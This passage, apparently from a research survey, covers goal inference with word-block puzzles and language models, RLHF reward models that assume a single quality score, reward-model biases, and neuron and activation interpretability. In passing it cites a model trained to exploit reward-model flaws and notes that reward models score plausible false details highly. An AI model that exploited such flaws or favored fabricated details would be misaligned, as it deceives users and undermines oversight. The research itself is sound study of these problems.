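4. It draws a new set of words at random, favoring those with high weights, and merges duplicates. Words that explain the actions badly tend to drop out.

For example, someone puts I on top of N and K, and the program proposes PINK. She then puts T on P. She would have to remove T before using P, so PINK loses most of its weight and the program drops it. A program that only completed partial words would keep proposing PINK.

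Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program with 100 people, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in or removed guesses as the towers grew. Four types of scenario tested different parts of the model. In one type, completing the visible letters was enough. In the other three, the actions ruled out plausible completions, the first few moves were misleading, or the word was long or uncommon. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses because participants never changed their guesses or never removed any.

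The overlap between two sets of guesses can range from 0 to 1. The program's overlap with people was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many words it tracked, and was highest when it tracked only two. Completing words without any planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. Full inverse planning over every dictionary word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 per scenario) scored 0.31. These differences are small, and people's guesses overlapped more with each other's, at 0.44.

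The program was also faster. When it tracked two words, it took 0.08 seconds per action, compared with 7.3 for the full calculation. It gave the true word a slightly higher average probability, 0.18 against 0.15. This may be because the visible letters were a better guide in these scenarios than the full calculation's model of how people stack blocks.

### The word nobody thought of

In one scenario, the word was CHUMP, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the moves to suggest JUMP and HUMP. Most people didn't propose CHUMP until the last of the 12 steps, and neither did the program when it tracked two words. The full calculation gave CHUMP a substantial probability by step 10, despite its low prior. People and the program were slower because the evidence couldn't raise CHUMP's probability until they had proposed it.

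If a program proposes a word with probability q on each try, the chance that it never proposes the word in n tries is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001 and the program makes two tries after each of 12 actions, that chance is about 98%. With 50 tries after each action, it falls to 55%. Dividing by the proposal probability does not help in runs where the word is never proposed, because it adjusts only the weights of proposed words.

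If q is zero, more tries make no difference. The program's prior covers many more words than RED, BED and SAD, but only those in one particular dictionary, so the program can't infer that someone is spelling her cat's name or sorting the blocks by color.

### Language models that propose goals in words

Completing partial words works only in word games, but a language model can propose goals for almost any situation and describe them in ordinary language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses one in its GOOD system, which talks to a user and keeps updating a list of what she might want. A shopper might first ask for cake ingredients and later add that the cake should serve 12 and contain no dairy.

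After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals. In one version of GOOD, a language model then compares the two sets in a random 30% of the possible pairs. The more likely set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

GOOD uses these points to estimate how often a set of goals would win, and represents its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown success rate. With W win points and L loss points, the mean is (W + 1) / (W + L + 2). GOOD acts on a set only if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses give a mean of 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. A set with one clear loss needs eight clear wins to qualify. GOOD drops a set when its loss score reaches 5.

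Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming, with a language model playing the users. In each area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat systems that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models also did the scoring, although human raters in a small study generally ranked the systems in the same order. GOOD scored far higher on interpretability, but that measure explicitly penalized systems that didn't display their goals.

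*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that also watches what the person does. The robot helps her cook, and a language model adds, scores and removes possible dishes as she acts and speaks. When the robot is unsure, it can ask a question, such as whether she wants red or white sauce.

To decide when to ask, it calculates the entropy of its probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when it is certain of one dish and log n when n dishes are equally likely. It asks if

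H > C log n

where C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. To choose a question, the robot imagines the possible answers and estimates how much each would reduce the entropy. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the likely dishes are oatmeal and a parfait.

In 967 simulated sessions without a list of recipes, the robot's best guess was right 57.5% of the time when it couldn't ask questions, and it caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session. When it could ask questions, it asked about two per session. Its best guess was then right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model, and it caused 3.1 to 4.1 unnecessary steps. GOOD was right 57% of the time and caused 13.4 unnecessary steps, but it had to work from language alone. The researchers also ran three trials with a real robot and people from their own research group.

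### Have these systems opened the list?

The simulated cooks made only 30 recipes, all pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies or parfaits. A language model easily proposes these dishes, so the results don't show how the robot would handle an unusual goal.

Ma and colleagues tested ranking goals separately from proposing them. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and reworded each of the five answers four times, giving GOOD 20 candidates that always included the right answer. GOOD compared the candidates in pairs and picked a correct one every time, while simpler ways of asking a language model were right 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model instead wrote ten candidates from the question alone, GOOD's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. Some of the drop may have come from harder comparisons rather than missing answers.

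Two other systems use a language model's list as a closed hypothesis space. In the system that Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, a language model reads a description of a scene and lists the possible goals. The program then gives them equal priors and runs inverse planning as if the list were complete. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe their hypothesis space as unbounded, but their program chooses among 20 hypotheses that the language model writes. They warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the method could then entrench.

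### Noticing that every proposal is wrong

The cooking robot asks questions when its proposals have similar probabilities, so it may not ask when they all fit badly. Suppose it gives pasta with red sauce a probability of 97% and three other dishes 1% each. The entropy is then only 12% of its maximum, so the robot asks nothing unless C is below 0.12. Given the same probabilities, it would also ask nothing if the person were making modeling dough for her children and pasta were only the closest match on its list.

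*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar signal. Its program infers beliefs and goals from a story, and a language model proposes a few possibilities for each. If the answer is uncertain, the program considers more mental states or earlier events. It stops when the answer is certain enough given the complexity of its model of the person, so a confident wrong answer also ends the search.

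One of the 20 hypotheses in Gelpí and colleagues' system is that the person chooses at random, which gives a rough check on absolute fit. This is the β = 0 case from the robot arm, and unlike "something else", it has a definite likelihood. In the block example, random choice gives the two moves a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125, while RED and BED each give them 0.085. If random choice had been on the list with an equal prior, it would have had the highest posterior, 0.41. That would have suggested that the list was missing something or that the person was careless.

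GOOD can also detect poor fit, because when it compares two equally unlikely sets, both lose a point. If this happens in every comparison, no set qualifies to be acted on, and GOOD eventually drops them all. However, this depends on a language model judging the goals to be unlikely, and in some configurations the same model proposed them.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest use of absolute fit. Its program plays games against opponents with unknown strategies. A language model proposes strategies and predicts the opponent's next move under each. The program then adds 0.3 × (r − V) to each strategy's value V, where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. It accepts a strategy only when V reaches 0.7. If V starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and one mistake then lowers V from 0.76 to 0.23. Until a strategy reaches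 0.7, the language model keeps proposing new ones, even if one strategy is far ahead of the others.

This still doesn't guarantee that the language model will ever propose the right strategy. Meanwhile, the program plays by its latest proposal. The language model is given the best earlier proposals when it writes new ones, which may keep it close to ideas that have already failed.

If the person is available, she can supply the missing goal, as long as the question allows that answer. The cooking robot looks for questions that best divide the dishes it has already thought of. "Red or white sauce?" does that well, but if the person is making modeling dough, "What are you making?" would be more useful because she could say so.

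## Preference models that assume a single scale of quality

The developers of a language model want it to serve millions of people, so they collect judgments from many of them and usually combine the results into one score for each answer. Their list of hypotheses contains every possible way of assigning those scores, but none in which the same answer is good for one judge and bad for another.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a language model converted to output a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a probability:

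P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is the choice model from the robot arm example, with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

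The formula's predictions can be false. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the formula scores A 2 points above C and predicts that 88% prefer A to C. But suppose three judges rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no score can represent such a cycle, whatever formula connects scores to choices.

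Training produces a score anyway. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that this score's predictions are the closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs that judges compared. For the three judges, every answer gets the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison, when the true figure is 67%.

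### Two groups of students

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students.

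The table adds invented numbers. High-income students make up 80% of the judges, and each student picks whichever answer is worth more to her.

| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 2.6 |
| Interview advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Pell Grant information | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

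The grant information has the highest average value and the lowest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the share of comparisons that each answer wins. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer matches the number in the data. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too.

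A comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much she prefers it. If the grant information were worth only 3 to low-income students, its average value would be 0.6, the lowest of any answer, but every student would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also find that the fitted ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average value when hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

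A Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. Most judges prefer A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so B gets the higher score. Without C, A would come first. The majority could also put A first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's share to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that real judges may have this incentive to misreport.

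### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a real reward model using HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, judges chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The input to a reward model trained on both halves doesn't include which criterion the judge used.

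They then scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with the judges about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. One version uses a bell curve with a mean and variance for each answer, and the categorical version divides the probability among a fixed set of scores. A cautious developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of their scores, here the 1st, which penalizes answers that judges disagree about.

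| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

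The improvement came from using the 1st percentile of the learned range of scores. Using the mean of that range favored the harmful answer more often than the single score did. These figures describe only the reward models' scores, because Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with those models.

The range of scores also helps to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's range. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical version, it also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. However, an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in the bell-curve version and from harmlessness data alone in the categorical version, so a developer with only one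 dataset would not know whether her r² was low.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation in this method leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't affect r², which is a ratio, but it makes the size of any one answer's spread hard to interpret. They also found that, on four datasets with split votes, the bell-curve model predicted preferences only about as well as Bradley–Terry.

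Fang and colleagues add two labels to some answers, one for whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. They prove that these labels determine both the mean and the spread. With one training dataset, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 73% for the plain bell-curve model to between 78% and 82%. The labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may reflect those models' existing ability to judge quality. Choosing answers by a low percentile again worked better than by a high one, which supports the earlier result.

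### Testing for a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues created their hidden context by mixing two sets of instructions. Judges with the same instructions disagree too, and developers often treat this as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labeled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear tasks or differing tastes in style.

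In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared preferences across widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, judges preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, but on LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so the conflict in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment also arises in practice. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which voters had rejected a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%.

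In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) test the single-score assumption on choices made by language models, which developers often use as judges. Seven models repeatedly compared pairs of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. If each item has a single score, with independent noise from the same distribution, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This holds for a family of formulas that includes Bradley–Terry.

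The choices violated this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues kept the question wording and option order the same. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

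Chawla and colleagues propose that each model switches at random between several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, and the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. For human choices about the car, it was about 2.6. The highest number came from one model's choices about city populations, a question with a right answer, so the rankings don't have to represent different values. Another model needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet its choices on those tasks also broke the rule, so adding mixtures to the list of hypotheses doesn't explain its inconsistency.

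When judges fall into several groups, comparing answers in pairs may not reveal what each group wants. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is everyone's second choice. Comparisons would also split evenly if half the judges ranked the answers B-A-C and half C-A-B, but then everyone's second choice would be A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind and says that developers need judges to rank three or more answers at once.

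Developers can also record who made each choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few scores and gives each judge her own weights on them, so it needs only a few comparisons from a new judge. How long a judge takes is also informative, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference in simulations and in a dataset of choices between money now and money later, where a method that used only the choices remained biased. In the college example, low-income students would presumably pick the grant information quickly.

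All of these methods assume that the judges have preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices reflect no underlying preference, so an extra score fitted to them would only describe noise.

### When one score is good enough

The textbook on RLHF calls the Bradley–Terry formula a "useful approximation" that often works well, and some of the evidence supports this. In the HH-RLHF experiment, adding the harmlessness data reduced agreement on helpfulness by only 4.4 percentage points. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of judges in one dataset prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while a strong majority prefer lists. Yet learning each judge's preference between the two formats improved a standard measure of prediction by at most 1.1%.

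*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes an advantage of the Borda count, which tends to favor compromise answers that no group strongly objects to. But comparisons don't measure how strongly anyone objects. In the college example, the essay advice is a compromise in that nobody ranks it last, yet low-income students still lose 18 units of value from it.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such losses, because a reward model can predict most choices correctly while consistently mispredicting those of the same minority. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a leading open reward model, acknowledges that one model may not fully capture conflicting preferences. A single score is therefore easier to defend when judges mostly agree than when a few people have much more at stake than the rest.

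### What a flexible network absorbs

A larger network would not solve the problem of the two groups, because the Borda theorem already assumes that the network can give every answer any score. The network's only input is the prompt and the answer, so if students from both groups send the same prompt, it must give the grant information the same score for both. It could learn a different score for each group only if the text revealed which group a student belonged to.

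A preference for long or flattering answers is different because the network can detect length and flattery in the text, so designers don't have to list them as features, as they did for the robot arm. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats. The reward model then predicts the judges' choices correctly, so checking its fit reveals no problem. The developers' mistake is to interpret the score as a measure of quality.

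To correct an explanation based on a single scale of quality, researchers have to think of the other influences on preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that known biases toward length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. They also found new biases involving the order of answers and the styles of particular language models. The repair method *BiasReducer* (2026) targets only seven predefined attributes, including length, formatting and confidence.

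Other methods search without a preset list. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the comparisons. It rediscovered the influence of length, formatting and apologetic refusals in a benchmark for reward models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ask a language model to read sample answers with their scores and propose attributes that the reward model might favor. Other language models then run a counterfactual test by rewriting answers to add or remove one attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the score but a separate language model prefers the answer without it. The program then drops weak candidates and tests variations of the best.

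Wang and colleagues applied this to a reward model that then led a major benchmark. Of 17 final candidates, 10 passed a test on new prompts. One was putting three spaces between words. In a follow-up test, adding plausible false details about invented events raised the score by 2.5 on average, a lead that the Bradley–Terry formula equates with a 93% chance of winning. The judge preferred the false details only 16% of the time. (A later section describes an audit of a language model that researchers trained to exploit flaws in reward models.)

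These results depend on who decides what counts as a bias. The 10 biases include suggesting professional help to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. Wang and colleagues checked the candidates by hand, but they too had to decide what people in general would want.

The search also depended on luck. One sample answer happened to contain a typing error, so the language model proposed typing errors, then doubled words, then extra spaces and finally triple spaces. In a separate test with planted biases, it rarely proposed attributes that appeared in almost none or almost all of the samples. Wang and colleagues found confirmed or possible biases in only 7 of their 20 topics and say they probably missed some.

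## Labelling a network's units and decisions from a fixed vocabulary

A reward model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer a single score. The parts of the network that compute these numbers are called units or neurons. One way to explain a network is to give each unit a label, such as "dog" or "legal language". Each label is a hypothesis about what makes the unit respond, and in early work the labels came from a list written in advance.

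### A unit for crosswalks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labeling for networks that recognize images. They merged several collections of images in which people had marked what the pixels show. The labels included 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colors.

Their program runs every image through the network and marks each unit's active regions, where its activation is in the top 0.5% for that unit. It then compares these regions with the ones people marked for each concept:

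overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Both areas are totals over the image set, and a perfect match scores 1. The unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. Otherwise it gets no label.

This cutoff works as a crude "none of these" option because overlap scores, unlike posteriors, don't have to add up to one, so a unit can score low for every concept on the list. But the cutoff is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share just 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of labeled units but not which networks had more of them. This gives some confidence in comparisons between networks, but it doesn't make any single label more trustworthy.

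In an invented example, a unit responds to horizontal lines, which are not on the list. Its active regions cover 1,000 patches, including parts of crosswalks, window blinds and stairs, which are on the list.

| Concept | Patches showing the concept | Patches shared with the unit | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 400 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Blinds | 600 | 150 | 0.10 |
| Stairs | 1,500 | 200 | 0.09 |
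| Horizontal lines (not listed) | 1,100 | 900 | 0.75 |

The program labels the unit "crosswalk", with a score four times the cutoff, although 80% of the unit's active area is outside crosswalks. In a similar real case, the program labeled a unit "crosswalk" that a person had labeled "horizontal lines".

A missing label is also ambiguous. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit that detects a concept absent from their images will score badly and look the same as a unit that detects nothing recognizable. Among the units that people could interpret in a network's highest layer, human raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of human ones. In the lowest layer they accepted 37% and 82%, because the program's list had too few of the simple colors and textures that those units respond to.

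The method also assumes that single units are the right things to label. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them that carried the same information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, which supports labelling the original units. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in a network of the same design, certain weighted combinations of units gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than single units did.

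### Longer labels and free text

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas kept the list of concepts but let a program join them with "and", "or" and "not". One unit's label became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Such labels fit better, but the improvement can come from combining wrong concepts. In the invented example, "crosswalk or blinds" raises the score from 0.17 to 0.21 and still misses what the unit detects. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues dropped the list and trained a program to describe a unit's active regions in free-form text.

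In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 text passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and asked it to explain what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations, with 1 being perfect. Of 307,200 neurons, only a little over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, later said that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

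A label could now be any concept that fits in a sentence, but a low score was hard to interpret. GPT-4 might have missed the right explanation or predicted badly from it, or the neuron might have no short explanation. Similarly, the robot arm could not distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push.

Explanations with high scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron responds to every text about some concept and to no other text. They tested these claims on new texts and intervened on the neurons to see whether the model's behavior changed as the explanations implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect.

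An explanation of a neuron can fail because it describes the texts that activate the neuron but not what the neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a language model more likely to write "John", whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about the Gospel writer. An automated description of this neuron covers only the texts that activate it, so it doesn't mention John.

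### One unit, several convincing meanings

A label can also be wrong because of which inputs researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT, an early language model, in each of four collections of text. A unit's top sentences could show one clear pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

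Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English. A longer list of labels would not have helped, because the sentences that contradicted the label were also missing. In the crosswalk example, a set of street photographs would contain few blinds or staircases to count against "crosswalk".

One remedy is to write new inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write passages based on its descriptions of neurons. These passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly right, but a passage written to match a description can't reveal a second role that the description leaves out. Tigges and colleagues mention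 a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

### A learned vocabulary with a measured remainder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. One explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. If so, researchers need to label patterns of activation across many neurons.

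A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a vocabulary of such patterns. Leaving aside a constant, it rewrites the activations x of one layer as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Here each d is a learned pattern, or dictionary entry, and f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the remainder e as small as possible while keeping most of the f values at zero. People or language models then label the entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system that automates the labelling and five new ways to score the labels.

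The remainder improves on the food inspector's catch-all because researchers can calculate it exactly for every input. But a small remainder does not show that the vocabulary is complete. Suppose the dictionary has an entry for "dog" but not "fox", and the network's pattern for foxes is 20 degrees from its pattern for dogs. The autoencoder can reconstruct a fox as a dog at 94% strength, which leaves only 12% of the squared length unexplained. If the fox pattern happens to be an exact mixture of "dog" and "orange", the remainder is zero, and researchers cannot detect the missing entry from it.

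A small remainder can also have a large effect on the network's output. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced a model's activations with their reconstructions. This affected the model's predictions much more than random changes of the same size to the activations did. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions, it did only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

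*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) examines the part of a network's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error. The other half appeared to contain fewer concepts that were missing from the dictionary. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A longer list may therefore recover some of what is missing, but the rest may not be expressible as a list of patterns at all.

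### Back to single neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder entries. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that much of the evidence for superposition had been misread.

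In an early image model, the best-known neuron with two seemingly unrelated functions responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If that is right, its functions seemed unrelated because the list of possible labels included cats and cars but not the shape they share. The article also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the best models below 0.01%.

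Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates, from preliminary checks of one open language model, that about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. One neuron for the Titanic was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but its jobs seemed unrelated because the labeling tool used only the preceding text.

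In November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view but measures something different, because they counted occasions on which a neuron acted. A neuron that contributes different concepts at different times could still contribute only one on each occasion.

Tigges and colleagues found that a language model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. An overly broad description could also pass this test, though. "US states" would probably separate a Colorado neuron's passages from random text about as well as "Colorado" would. In a stricter test, they switched a neuron off and put back activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired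 73% of the repairable damage.

They concentrated on strong activations because the weak ones seem to matter little. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blog post by inneratom-ai, applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every label is right, an explanation of one prediction by a large model may therefore have far too many parts for a person to read.

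### Translating activations into text

A newer method describes the whole pattern of activations at one point in a text instead of labelling each neuron or dictionary entry. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns the activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the activations from that text. Training rewards text that allows accurate recovery.

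Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 if the recovery is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. As with a sparse autoencoder, the measure also shows how much is left unexplained, but the vocabulary is now ordinary language, which can describe things that no entry in the autoencoder's dictionary covers.

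The score applies to the whole text, so it can't show whether each sentence is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model the start of a rhyme about a carrot, the description included a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the rhyme. False details usually fit the general theme, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighboring words. People can check claims about the input against the input, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that claims about a model's internal reasoning may be wrong in the same way and are harder to check.

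A counterfactual test can sometimes help. The description of the rhyme suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When the edit was strong enough, it changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the model was planning the rhyme, but the description may be incomplete, since the edit often failed.

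Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes methods that directly inspect activations more urgent. Translating activations into text is one such method, but Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Anthropic's researchers look for themes in the translations instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

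### Decisions as a mixture of rules

Researchers can also describe a network's decisions without examining its internal parts. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) do this with a fixed list of rules. In one of their tasks, a hidden program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100, and people judge which other numbers it is likely to produce.

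Lake and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model with 5,084 possible rules, such as "even numbers", "multiples of 8" or "from 80 to 89". They then trained it further on people's answers. It became better at predicting people than the Bayesian model was, but its answers no longer had to follow from the 5,084 rules. To interpret them, Lake and colleagues approximated the network's answers with a mixture of those rules:

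P(yes to x) ≈ (1 − γ) × (total weight of the rules that include x) + γ × 0.5

The weights sum to one, and γ is the share of answers that the formula treats as random guesses. A program chooses the weights and γ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's answers and the formula's, averaged over all 100 numbers. A small penalty favors mixtures that put most of their weight on a few rules.

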